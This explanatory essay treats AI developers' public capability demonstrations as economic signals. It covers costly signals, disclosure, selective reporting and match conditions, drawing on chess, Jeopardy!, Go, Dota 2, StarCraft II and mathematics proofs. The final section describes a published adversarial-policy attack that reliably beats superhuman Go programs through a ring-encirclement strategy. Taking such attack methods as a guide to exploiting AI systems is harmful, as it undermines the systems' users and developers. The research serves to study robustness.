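# Public capability demonstrations as strategic signals by AI developers

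## What a public demonstration is and when it works as a signal

In March 2016 Google DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, matched its program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who had won 18 international titles at the board game Go. They played five games in Seoul, streamed live, and AlphaGo won four. Hardly anyone watching could have examined the program, but they didn't need to examine it to judge how well it played Go, because a program that beats Lee four times in a week plays better than nearly every human alive. It was much harder to tell what the result meant for anything other than Go, and DeepMind had also picked the game, the opponent and the date.

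The match was a capability demonstration, meaning a public showing, arranged or announced by a developer, of something its AI system can do. Matches against champions are one form. At a launch event, company staff present a system on stage or in a video. A benchmark score measures how well the system did on a fixed set of test questions, and a competition result compares its answers with those of human entrants, for example in a mathematics olympiad. A developer can also publish the solution to a problem that researchers had not solved, or announce a model and describe what it can do while withholding it from the public.

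Rivals watch a demonstration to learn how far ahead the developer is and which methods work. Investors want to know whether the system will earn money, governments whether it matters for security or needs regulating, and the public whether it is useful or threatening. A demonstration reaches all of them at once, but the developer often wants them to believe different things. It may want investors to think its lead is large and regulators to think the danger is small.

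In economics, a signal is an observable action from which others infer something they cannot see. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that companies do not choose which of their actions count as signals, because anything visible can be one, including what they leave unsaid. A postponed launch or a missing score may therefore be a signal too. Whether a demonstration deserves belief depends mostly on what would happen if a developer with a weaker system tried the same thing. If that developer would lose more than it gained by faking the result, the demonstration is a costly signal. If faking is free and impossible to catch, the demonstration is cheap talk. If the developer could withhold a result but not fake one, economists call the demonstration verifiable disclosure.

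### Costly signals and cheap talk

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked what an employer who cannot see an applicant's productivity could learn from a diploma. In his example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2, in money and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a bar *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. An applicant who doesn't study therefore gets 1. A less productive applicant who studies up to the bar gets 2 − *y*\* after the cost of education, so they won't study if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive applicant gets 2 − *y*\*/2, so they will study if *y*\* is below 2. If the bar is between 1 and 2, the diploma sorts the two groups perfectly, and experience confirms the employer's belief that it indicates productivity, even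 though education makes nobody more productive in the example.

The diploma works as a signal here only because it costs the two groups different amounts. If both groups paid the same, they would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from the diploma. Greater expense alone adds no information. A bar at 1.9 sorts applicants no better than a bar at 1.1, and the capable group pays more to clear it.

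A weak AI developer usually runs a greater risk of failing in public than a strong one. Suppose beating a champion adds 10 points to a developer's reputation and losing subtracts 10. A developer with a 90% chance of winning expects to gain 8 points from playing, while one with a 20% chance expects to lose 6. Only the stronger developer should play, so offering to play is evidence of strength even before the match begins. Spending on the stage and film crew is weaker evidence, since these cost a weak developer as much as a strong one, but it can still be informative. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) describes a second kind of costly signal, in which everyone pays the same but only some benefit enough to justify it. For example, a lavish launch might be worth paying for only if a company expects its customers to stay, in which case the launch is evidence that it does.

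Spence also notes that a signal can work for some jobs and not for others, because the difficulty of sending it may depend on one ability and not another. Programs that were bad at Go could not beat Lee, but being bad at translation would not have made winning any harder.

A chief executive can promise that the next model will be far smarter without spending anything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients can't check this, mainly because "best" is too vague. Such talk can still be informative, however. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a better-informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's can convey a range in which the truth lies, but nothing more precise.

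A small calculation shows how coarse the range can get. Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The developer wants its audience to guess 1 point above the truth, and dislikes errors equally in either direction. Exact figures wouldn't be credible, because the audience would know that every developer wanted to add a point. The developer can credibly say only whether quality is "below 3" or "above 3", and the audience then guesses the midpoint, 1.5 or 6.5. A developer at exactly 3 wants a guess of 4, which is 2.5 away from both, so it has no preference. Developers above 3 prefer to say "above 3", and those below prefer "below 3". If developers want to exaggerate by 2.5 points or more, even these statements aren't credible and the audience learns nothing.

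According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when the two sides want the same thing, and nothing when their interests are directly opposed. A developer raising money is close to the second case. It wants investors to think as highly of its model as possible, so it would make the same claim whether or not it were true.

### Why silence should give a developer away

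*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. Most benchmark scores fall somewhere between the two because a developer could misreport a score, but outsiders can rerun the test once they have access to the model. A formal proof, which a computer program can check step by step, is close to the verifiable end. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) gives a product demonstration as one example of what makes a salesman's information verifiable.

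If developers can prove their models' quality for free, all but the one with the worst model will do so, and investors can infer quality from silence. For example, imagine ten developers whose models have qualities 1 to 10, one of each, and investors who pay for expected quality. If all ten stay silent, investors can't tell them apart and pay the average, 5.5. The developer with the 10 gains 4.5 by proving it. Investors then know that the remaining models range from 1 to 9 and pay only 5 for each, so the developer with the 9 proves its quality too. That lowers the average to 4.5, and the developer with the 8 does the same. Eventually only the developers with the 1 and the 2 are silent, and investors pay 1.5 for either model. The developer with the 2 then proves its quality, which leaves only the developer with the 1 silent.

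Economists call this unravelling, and it doesn't require competitors. Grossman imagines a single seller who labels a box "at least six apples". If the box held seven, the seller would have earned more by writing seven, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. They conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since the seller expects this, he may as well state the true number.

### Why it often doesn't

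AI developers do not disclose everything, and the theory gives good reasons why. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unravelling, the process that leads sellers to disclose fully. Four of them are that disclosure costs nothing, quality has a single dimension, sellers know their own quality, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

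Even a cheap demonstration hurts an AI developer in one way, because it gives competitors a target and perhaps a hint about what works. Suppose this reduces the developer's payoff from disclosing by 2 points in the example above. A developer at 10 still discloses, because it keeps 8 instead of the 5.5 it would get by staying silent. Developers at 9, 8, 7 and 6 then disclose too. A developer at 5 would keep 3, which is exactly what investors pay for a silent developer once only those at 1 to 5 remain, so it has no reason to disclose. Investors can then infer only that a silent developer is somewhere from 1 to 5. Dranove and Jin report the same pattern from the theoretical literature, in which only sellers above some threshold disclose when disclosure is costly.

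An AI developer probably loses more by demonstrating a more capable model, since rivals learn more from a stronger showing. A loss that grows with capability affects disclosure more than a fixed loss does. If proving a model's quality gave away half its value, the developer of a model worth 10 would keep only 5, less than the 5.5 it would get by staying quiet. No developer would disclose, including the one with the best model.

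Audiences also don't know what evidence exists. Milgrom says his result requires buyers who can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", and he calls this an extreme assumption. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the developers at each quality level have no proof to offer, perhaps because they never ran the test. Silence then often means only that a developer has no proof. Developers with proof reveal a quality of 5 or more and hide a quality of 4 or less. Investors value any silent developer at about 4.6, including one with proof that its quality is 1.

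Developers also choose which tasks to show. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the seller has many pieces of evidence but the buyer can take in only a few, so the seller shows the most favourable ones. A buyer who knows how many pieces there were can correct for this by assuming that none of the unseen pieces is more favourable than the weakest one shown. The public seldom knows how many tasks or runs a developer tried, so it cannot correct properly. A model can also be excellent at mathematics and poor at something else, so there is no single scale on which the public could take silence to mean the lowest ability. Rosenstock observes that companies so routinely stress a good result on one metric and omit poor results on related ones that people call it business as usual rather than deception.

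Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes an investor at a share offering who sees an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by the firm's bankers, and an impressive demonstration of new technology. Only the demonstration has no outside reviewer. A careful investor would discount it most, but there is some evidence that people are not careful enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and hid bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was hidden, at least without repeated feedback. Users of a released model get that feedback within weeks, but outsiders may wait a long time for it if the model is unreleased.

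Even a good result can deter disclosure. Dranove and Jin mention sellers who score well today but withhold their scores because they fear being obliged to disclose later, when they may score lower. A developer that publishes a record test result might reasonably expect questions if it doesn't publish the next model's result.

### Signals that are hard to fake

Because a signal's cost is often hard to measure, Rosenstock suggests asking how hard it would be to send the signal without having what it stands for. Thomson's gazelles leap high when they see a predator, which a slow or sick gazelle cannot do well. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite field observations that wild dogs were more likely to chase the gazelles that leapt less. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but this signal is much weaker because harmless frogs have evolved the same colours. Rosenstock treats fakeability as a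 matter of degree, and sees fakeability and cost as two ways of looking at the same incentive.

An edited video is close to the frog's end of this range, while a live match is closer to the gazelle's, because the opponent chooses half the moves and the developer cannot rehearse them. Computer scientists have made this idea precise as "proof of knowledge." Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain that in such a procedure, someone who has the ability must always be able to convince the examiner, and someone who lacks it must almost never be able to. This is easier when the examiner can ask questions along the way, because otherwise the person being tested has to answer all of them in advance.

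Proofs of knowledge should also appeal to a developer worried about rivals, because they can establish an ability while revealing little else. A correct solution to an open problem shows that somebody found it, but need not reveal how the developer trained the system. It also need not reveal how much of the work people did, so it is better evidence about the solution than about the system. Rivals still learn that the feat is possible, and that alone may be quite valuable to them.

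Hard-to-fake signals can become easier to fake. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A benchmark score that closely reflects ability at first becomes a weaker measure of it once developers can attract customers and investment by raising the score itself. Rosenstock also worries that a company can make self-interested claims through academic or government channels, where readers expect people to share information in good faith.

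### Capability and intention

A developer can prove that a system has a capability by demonstrating it. Audiences also want to know whether the developer intends to release the system, sell it to armed forces or hold it back, and a demonstration can't prove this because the developer hasn't made those choices yet. Rosenstock argues that we can't tell an honest commitment from an insincere one because we can't detect intentions. An audience can, however, consider how much the developer would lose by breaking its commitment.

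*Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this idea to AI. It defines a costly signal more narrowly than Spence does, as a statement or action for which the sender would suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it backed down. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms by how and when the sender incurs the cost.

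| Mechanism | How the sender pays | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | In lost standing, if it breaks a public commitment | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Installment costs | In the future, over time | Continuing to account for the use of AI chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later actions can offset the cost | Investment in more interpretable AI models |

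All of these examples concern intention. A company that builds testing facilities gives evidence that it takes testing seriously, but almost none about how strong its next model will be. The same mechanisms can also support a claim about capability. For example, a developer that names a date and an opponent months ahead has tied its hands, because people will notice if it withdraws.

How much these signals prove depends on whether they are costly to the sender. A company risks little by committing to test its models if outsiders can't see when it breaks that commitment. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from firms in other countries. Between states, more than lost sales is at stake. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science article, notes that bad outcomes, including war, can follow when nobody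 can send a credible signal.

Developers often signal both capability and intention with one demonstration, and not always on purpose. AlphaGo's match showed that the system was strong at Go and that Google was willing to put money and its reputation behind this kind of research. The two signals overlap most when a developer announces a powerful model but withholds it. The developer is then claiming that the model can do something dangerous or valuable, and that the company will forgo revenue to be careful. The second claim depends on the first. Withholding a model is decent evidence of caution only if the model is strong enough that releasing it would earn a lot of money, so an audience that cannot check the model has little reason to credit the restraint. A rival may believe the claim about capability but doubt the restraint, and speed up its own work.

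For this reason, CSET argues that the choice includes how to reveal a capability and through which channels, as well as whether to "conceal or reveal" it. A developer could, for instance, let outside examiners test a withheld model in private and publish only their conclusion. Investors and governments would then have better evidence of the capability than the company's word, while rivals would learn less about how the system works than they would from a full public demonstration.

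## How developers choose what to show

In 1989 IBM hired several graduate students from Carnegie Mellon University whose machine, Deep Thought, had become the first computer to beat a chess grandmaster in a tournament. One of them, Murray Campbell, recalls in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that IBM wanted to know whether the best players had some quality that computers would lack for the foreseeable future. The students thought a machine could beat the world champion within a few years, while other researchers expected it to take decades. At IBM they built Deep Blue, which lost a match to the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won a rematch in 1997.

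Chess also suited IBM's business. Horgan interviewed the team between the two matches for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. The team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, said the project was part of IBM's research on parallel processing, in which many processors work on one problem at once. An IBM public relations manager sat in on the interview and called chess "the perfect model" for understanding the technique.

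After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, IBM wanted another challenge of the same kind. According to Time's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson*, the idea came in 2004, when an IBM manager, Charles Lickel, saw nearly all the diners in a restaurant crowd around the televisions to watch Ken Jennings on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Lickel suggested building a computer contestant. According to Ferrucci (2013), who eventually led the project, senior executives pitched the idea around the company for several years, and most people thought it couldn't be done. At the end of 2006, his group estimated in a feasibility study that it would take three to five years. Ferrucci's slide presentation *Building Watson* (2010) listed what IBM hoped to get from the machine: scientific advances, usefulness to its customers, and "The Next Deep Blue".

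In 1996 Campbell told Horgan that people were so far ahead of computers at Go that the game was "just not interesting". Twenty years later, Go had become the obvious target. When DeepMind announced AlphaGo in January 2016, Dunham's *Man vs machine* quoted the company's Demis Hassabis calling Go the "holy grail" of AI since Deep Blue's victory. Earlier Go programs had played only as well as human amateurs.

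The AI laboratory OpenAI chose Dota 2, a battle game for two teams of five, for practical reasons. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), cofounder Greg Brockman describes going down the list of the most popular games on Twitch, a site where people watch others play. League of Legends came first, but it didn't run on the Linux operating system and had no interface through which a program could play. Dota 2 was the first game on the list with everything the team needed. Brockman also liked games because the team would know for sure when it had succeeded. OpenAI showed the results but kept the technology to itself. According to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026), Brockman later explained that this was partly because DeepMind was working on a different game and "had nothing" yet.

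### What the choices have in common

Five criteria recur in these accounts. Outsiders should already respect the task, the result should be hard to dispute, and there should be a human standard to beat. The goal should be difficult but just within reach, and failure should have only minor consequences. The four cases meet some of these criteria much better than others.

Chess has the strongest claim to respect from people who don't play it. Campbell points out that hundreds of millions of people play chess and associate it with strategy, foresight and logic. Go has a similar standing in East Asia, where people have linked it with scholarship and creativity for centuries, according to the historian Hansen Hsu (2020) in *AI and Play, Part 2*. Dota 2 has a weaker claim because most people who don't play it don't know how hard it is, but it did have a large audience that could tell good play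 from bad.

All four games produce a clear winner, but the winner isn't always the better player. *Jeopardy!* contestants bet part of their winnings on certain questions, and a single large bet can decide a game. In *Building Watson*, a paper with the same title as the slides, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) warn that a few games give no statistically meaningful measure of how well a system answers questions. They measured this separately from the public demonstration, using thousands of old questions that the system had not seen.

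Game demonstrations compared AI systems with human champions. An open mathematics problem also allows a comparison with human experts, since its fame usually comes from good mathematicians' failure to solve it.

Difficulty is harder to judge in advance. Campbell placed chess "somewhere in the middle" in 1996, since computers had already mastered checkers and were hopeless at Go. A developer can also make a task easier by narrowing it. IBM and the producers of *Jeopardy!* agreed to leave out questions with pictures or sound, and those that need special instructions from the host. OpenAI started with one-on-one Dota instead of the full team game, but still misjudged the difficulty. Brockman told Brightman (2018), in *Games Pushing AI to New Heights*, that for about two months the team's goal was just to beat a fairly good player on OpenAI's staff, and that it missed that goal every week.

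Ideally, a developer picks a task that it privately thinks is easier than outsiders believe. Ferrucci saw *Jeopardy!* this way, as the Deep Blue team had seen chess. If everyone had expected the machines to win, their victories would have changed few minds.

In some cases, failing in public could hurt the developer. Ferrucci calls the balance of risk and reward "daunting" and says he was the only one willing to take on the challenge in public. He recruited scientists partly by arguing that even a failure would advance the field. Losing to a champion probably does less damage when few people expect the machine to win. IBM lost in 1996 and came back with a better machine. OpenAI lost at the full team game in 2018, having put its chances at 30–40%. In The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, Brockman said he saw it as his job to play professionals in public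 "even if we lose". But when defeat does almost no harm, weak developers can offer to play too, so audiences learn little from the offer and have to wait for the result.

IBM also considered relevance to its business, the criterion on which Watson did worst. IBM hoped to use Watson for medical diagnosis, but Hansen Hsu reports that the system had trouble with inconsistently written health records and has not succeeded in medicine.

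### Rehearsing in private

Developers usually have a good idea of how a system will do before the public sees it. DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against other Go programs, and it won all but one of 500 games, according to Google's *AlphaGo*. In October 2015 the company invited Fan Hui, the European champion, to its London office, where AlphaGo beat him 5–0 in private. The referee, Toby Manning, recalls in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that DeepMind had him sign a non-disclosure agreement before telling him what the event was. DeepMind announced the victory in January 2016, along with the coming match against Lee Sedol. If Fan had won, the public might never have heard about the match.

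IBM used rehearsals to find weaknesses as well as to measure strength. In *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (Spicer, 2005), Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, said that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played the machine daily before the 1997 match. Benjamin would take back moves and try others until he found something it handled badly, which the team would then try to fix. By 2010, Watson had won 64% of its sparring games against former *Jeopardy!* contestants.

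OpenAI was still testing and changing its game-playing bot in the week of its first big public match, in 2017. The team had put its chances of winning at about 50/50. Professionals played the bot one against one in a locker room beneath a Seattle arena. One of them, Pajkatt, lost two games and then won the third with a choice of items that the bot had never seen in training. OpenAI added those items to the training games, and several team members stayed up all night changing the system. The crowd at the stage match saw the repaired version. Afterwards OpenAI let people play the bot on about 50 computers, and they soon found other ways to beat it.

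A private win may also be easier than a public one. Joe Hoane, a programmer on the Deep Blue team, told Horgan that grandmasters don't give their best "unless there's money on the line".

When developers demonstrate a system publicly only after it succeeds in private, people who see only the public demonstrations will think such systems are better than they typically are. Suppose three systems would beat a champion 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. If all three play in public, they win half their matches on average. If each developer first requires three private wins in a row, the weakest system qualifies less than 1% of the time, the middle one 12.5% and the strongest 51%. The systems that qualify win 73% of their public matches on average.

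This doesn't make the public match unfair, because it is a new trial and the system can still lose. Publishing the private trial, as DeepMind did with the Fan Hui games, gives more reason for suspicion, because the developer can see the result before deciding whether to tell anyone.

Developers also choose when to stop competing. Campbell expected the 1997 match to end in a draw, probably followed by a rematch. When Deep Blue won instead, IBM turned down Kasparov's request for another match because, Campbell says, it had achieved its goal. A developer that plays until it wins and then stops will end on a victory even if its overall record is a losing one. Over the two matches, Kasparov scored 6.5 points to Deep Blue's 5.5, though the total understates the strength of the 1997 machine, which was about twice as fast as its predecessor and had more chess knowledge built in.

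The evidence that developers always wait for private success before demonstrating a system publicly is mixed. Adam Nedeff, a researcher for the National Archives of Game Show History, writes that IBM alerted *Jeopardy!* when its programmers were positive that Watson was ready. But by the time Ferrucci and colleagues published the 64% figure, IBM had already agreed with the producers on which questions to exclude, and they said then that Watson still needed to improve to compete with the best players. OpenAI went ahead in 2018 even though it expected to lose. Other results stayed private. Feng-hsiung Hsu's machines played many test games against Hitech, a rival computer at Carnegie Mellon, and in 2005 he still wouldn't tell Spicer who had won, because Hitech's developer had asked him not to.

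### How many attempts lie behind a result

Selection is a bigger problem when a developer takes several measurements and publishes the best. Suppose it tests 10 equally good variants of a model, and each benchmark score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. That is roughly the error for a model that answers about 70% of 500 questions correctly, since it might have scored higher or lower on a different 500. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 10 scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 3.1 points, above the true score. If every variant's true score is 70, the developer can expect to announce about 73.

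A developer that tests private variants on a public leaderboard and publishes the best one tends to get an inflated score, even if it reports every published score accurately. The expected overstatement is 1.1 points with two variants and 5 points with 100. The overstatement is smaller if the variants all answer the same questions, because they then share some of their good or bad luck.

In practice, some variants really are better than others. Suppose their true abilities also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 10 scores will then be about 4.4 points above the average, and half of that gap will reflect greater ability. Trying many variants is therefore a sensible way to find a good model, though the winning score will tend to overstate its ability. The developer can correct this by retesting the winner on new questions and publishing only the second score. Ferrucci's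 team took a similar precaution with Watson, choosing its test questions at random so that nobody could unconsciously favour the kinds it was good at.

The number of tasks, runs or variants tried matters even more for a single spectacular success. Suppose a developer's model is equally likely to be strong, solving 20% of open problems of some kind, or weak, solving 1%. The developer announces that the model has solved one.

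| What the audience knows | Chance that the model is strong |
|---|---|
| The developer tried one problem and solved it | 95% |
| It tried 100 and solved at least one | 61% |
| It tried 100 and solved exactly one | Almost zero |

If a strong model has a 20% chance of solving each problem and a weak model has a 1% chance, success on a single attempt is good evidence that a model is strong. But given 100 problems, the weak model has a 63% chance of solving at least one, so the audience learns little from hearing about one success. If the audience also learns that the other 99 attempts failed, the announcement becomes excellent evidence that the model is weak, since a strong model would have solved about 20. The number of attempts doesn't affect whether the solution is correct, so it matters only to someone who wants to predict how the model will do on the next problem.

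### Why mathematics

Open mathematics problems meet most of the criteria better than the games did. Good mathematicians have failed to solve the famous ones for decades, a computer can check a formal proof, and a failed attempt doesn't hurt the developer's reputation because nobody hears about it. A laboratory can also try hundreds of problems and see which ones it solves, whereas IBM had to judge years ahead whether *Jeopardy!* was within reach.

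Laboratories' motives for turning to these problems in 2025 and 2026 are more disputed than IBM's for playing chess. Guo Ruidong gave a sceptical explanation in a November 2026 column for the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, *证明黎曼猜想，是一场踩中IPO节点的意外吗* ("Did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis coincide with an IPO by accident?"). Guo lists OpenAI's September announcement on the Navier–Stokes equations, its 722 manuscripts in October and the Riemann proof found with Anthropic's Claude in November, and asks why such an abstract subject keeps making headlines. He argues that solving real-world problems is slow, expensive and uncertain, so proofs give technology companies the most publicity for their money when they want to sustain a story of progress towards general AI.

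Guo also points to the timing. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on the proof, posted it the day after the company's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing terrible, denied that it was a publicity stunt and said the final checks had finished only the day before. Guo replies that investors enjoyed the good news whatever the motive. That may be true, but the date is weak evidence of a plan, because a company that wanted the proof to help it raise money would have done better to announce it before selling the shares.

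The main reply to Guo is that a proof is among the hardest results to fake. A developer can edit a video or pick a flattering benchmark, but it can't publish a correct proof of a famous conjecture unless a person or a model has found one. A proof can still be cheap publicity for a laboratory with a very capable model. Like Spence's diploma, it is good evidence of ability if those without that ability would find it much more expensive, or impossible, to obtain.

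Guo's argument about the story of general AI is better supported. A proof is strong evidence that a system can do mathematics, at least with the help it had, but much weaker evidence that it can run a business or develop a drug, where there is often no quick way to check an answer. If laboratories favour mathematics because success is easy to verify, the public will see many more successes there than in other fields, and may overestimate how well the systems do elsewhere. Laboratories could make the evidence more informative by naming their problems in advance, including some outside mathematics, and reporting every attempt.

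## Matches against human champions

Before a champion plays a machine, the two sides have to agree on the number of games (very few in the most famous matches), the time limits, the equipment and how much each may learn about the other beforehand. These terms affect who wins and what the result proves.

| Match | Format | Machine's result | Chance of doing this well if the sides were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
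| Deep Blue v Garry Kasparov, chess, 1997 | Six games at tournament speed | 3.5–2.5 | 50% |
| Watson v Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Two televised games, winnings added together | $77,147 against $24,000 and $21,600 | Not comparable |
| AlphaGo v Lee Sedol, Go, 2016 | Five games | 4–1 | 19% |
| AlphaGo v Ke Jie, Go, 2017 | Three games | 3–0 | 12.5% |
| AlphaStar v Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, StarCraft II, 2018–2019 | Five private games against each, then one live game against Komincz | 10–0, then 0–1 | 0.6% |
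| OpenAI Five v the team OG, Dota 2, 2019 | Best of three | 2–0 | 25% |

DeepMind said more than 200 million people watched Lee's match. IBM counted about 74 million hits on its website during the 1997 match, though one visitor can produce many hits. Watson played on national television over three evenings. The Dota 2 and StarCraft II matches streamed online, mostly to people who already followed those games.

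### What a few games can prove

The last column of the table treats every game that someone won as a coin toss. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. If the players were equal, Deep Blue would win at least two of three decisive games half the time, so the score alone was almost no evidence that it was the stronger player. Kasparov also resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon concluded he could probably have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

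The scores of the Go matches are only slightly better evidence. A longer record made AlphaGo's superiority clear by 2017. According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's look back at these matches, an improved AlphaGo played 60 games online under the name Master without losing one. A player no stronger than its opponents would have essentially no chance of doing that. Ke's match, a few months later, added little to this evidence beyond formal conditions and the world's top player as the opponent.

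Lee's match was more informative because the two sides had agreed to play all five games whatever the score. Lee was already down 3–0 when he won the fourth game, the subject of Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016). Had play stopped once the match was decided, AlphaGo would have left Seoul unbeaten. Lee's 78th move led AlphaGo into a series of poor replies. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% after its mistake on move 79, and the estimate collapsed only around move 87. Shead's *Is Google DeepMind's Go win a turning point for AI research?* reports that the commentator Michael Redmond saw what looked like a similar mistake at move 48 of the fifth game, but AlphaGo recovered and won.

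Lee never played AlphaGo again, so nobody could find out whether he would have learned to exploit the weakness. DeepMind retired the program from competition after it beat Ke, and OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from public competition after it beat OG. IBM had done the same with Deep Blue. By the time of Ke's match, some people cared less about the outcome than about what they could do with the technology. DeepMind's event in Wuzhen, China, also included games in which professionals played alongside AlphaGo. In MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, a local Go teacher said he was "indifferent to the results now".

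The human players also had less opportunity to prepare than the developers. Kasparov's whole career was on record, but IBM declined to give him Deep Blue's recent practice games, and its team could adjust the program between games. Lee could study only the five formal games that an older, weaker AlphaGo had played against Fan Hui. Those games may have hurt him more than they helped. After losing the first three games of his own match, Lee said he had "misjudged AlphaGo". DeepMind used a different version of AlphaStar in each private StarCraft II game, so a weakness that a player spotted in one game might not appear in the next.

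### Buzzers, heroes and cameras

A *Jeopardy!* contestant has to answer correctly and faster than the others. Contestants may buzz only after the host has finished reading, when a light comes on, and anyone who buzzes early is locked out for a quarter of a second. Watson received an electronic signal instead of the light. The producers asked that it press a physical button, which it could do within about ten milliseconds. The humans competed mainly by listening to the host and anticipating the light, but their timing was much less consistent than Watson's.

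Suppose each of the three contestants could correctly answer 85% of the clues, independently of the others. If all three were equally quick on the buzzer, each would correctly answer about a third of the clues. If Watson always buzzed first when it had an answer, it would correctly answer 85%, and each human about 7%. Contestants with equal knowledge can therefore win very different amounts. Watson wasn't always first in the real match, but Jennings and Rutter knew many answers they never got to give.

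The rules also hurt Watson. It received the clues as text and couldn't hear the other contestants, so it once repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given. In the category "U.S. Cities", it answered "Toronto". It lost little because it had bet only $947, but viewers saw a weakness that the final score didn't reflect.

In Dota 2, each player controls a hero with its own abilities, and much of a professional team's skill lies in choosing five heroes that work well together and against the other five. The game had 117 heroes when OpenAI Five met OG, the reigning world champions, but the match allowed only 17. That left about 4.9 million ways to fill the two teams, compared with about 22 quadrillion in the full game. Much of what OG had learned over years of choosing from the full set was useless under these rules. OpenAI had tried training with 25 heroes, but the system didn't improve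 fast enough to challenge professionals.

An earlier event had shown how much the choice of heroes mattered. In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two games against a team of strong players, most of them commentators or former professionals. OpenAI let the audience pick the system's heroes for the third game, and the system lost.

In StarCraft II, players build an economy and command an army in real time, so a machine with a mediocre strategy can win by clicking faster and more precisely than any person could. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents. But during battles, when speed matters most, AlphaStar had bursts of well over 1,000 actions a minute, and the human averages included many redundant clicks. AlphaStar could also see its own units and all visible enemy units at once, while a human has to move a camera around the map.

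Hsu writes that AlphaStar showed it could beat top players without these advantages. The ten private victories don't support that claim, because the versions that won them did not have to use the in-game camera. DeepMind trained a new version that had to use it, and Komincz beat that version in the only live game. That game doesn't prove that the camera requirement caused the loss, since the new version had trained for only about a week and Komincz had already played five games against related versions.

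### Testing against more people

DeepMind and OpenAI both later tested their systems more widely, with quite different results. For four days in April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play OpenAI Five online, still with the 17 heroes. It won 99.4% of its games, with 7,215 wins and 42 losses. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 beat it at least once. Most of these teams were much weaker than OG, so the results don't show much about how OpenAI Five would do against other champions. They are good evidence, however, that OG's two losses weren't a fluke and that the system had no weakness that ordinary players could easily find in a few days.

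A wider test later in 2019 made AlphaStar look less superhuman but more broadly capable. DeepMind entered it anonymously in StarCraft II's ordinary online rankings in Europe. It now had to use a camera, could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and played all three of the game's species on the usual maps. In the earlier games, everyone had played a single species on a single map, and the species wasn't the one Wünsch usually played. Under the new rules, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but some players still ranked above it, which the earlier 10–0 score would not have suggested.

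### Beating superhuman Go programs

A much more serious weakness turned up in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, a free program that plays better than any human. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The training rewarded the adversary only for beating KataGo, so it didn't need to become good at Go in general. It could also run KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

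Go players capture stones by surrounding them completely, and the resulting strategy exploits this. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until KataGo can no longer save it, and the adversary captures it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that this works in more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The strategy also transfers to other superhuman Go programs, and an amateur can learn to use it.

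Letting KataGo examine more positions per move helps only somewhat. Wang and colleagues found that the adversary, examining only 600 positions per move, still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million. Yet the adversary plays Go poorly, and Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly (described on the site's *Human games* page). The adversary was at a slight disadvantage because it predicted his moves as if he were a weakened KataGo, but it is hard to imagine a novice beating a strong player with any handicap like that. The adversary can therefore lose to a novice even though it can beat KataGo, which can beat the world's best professionals.

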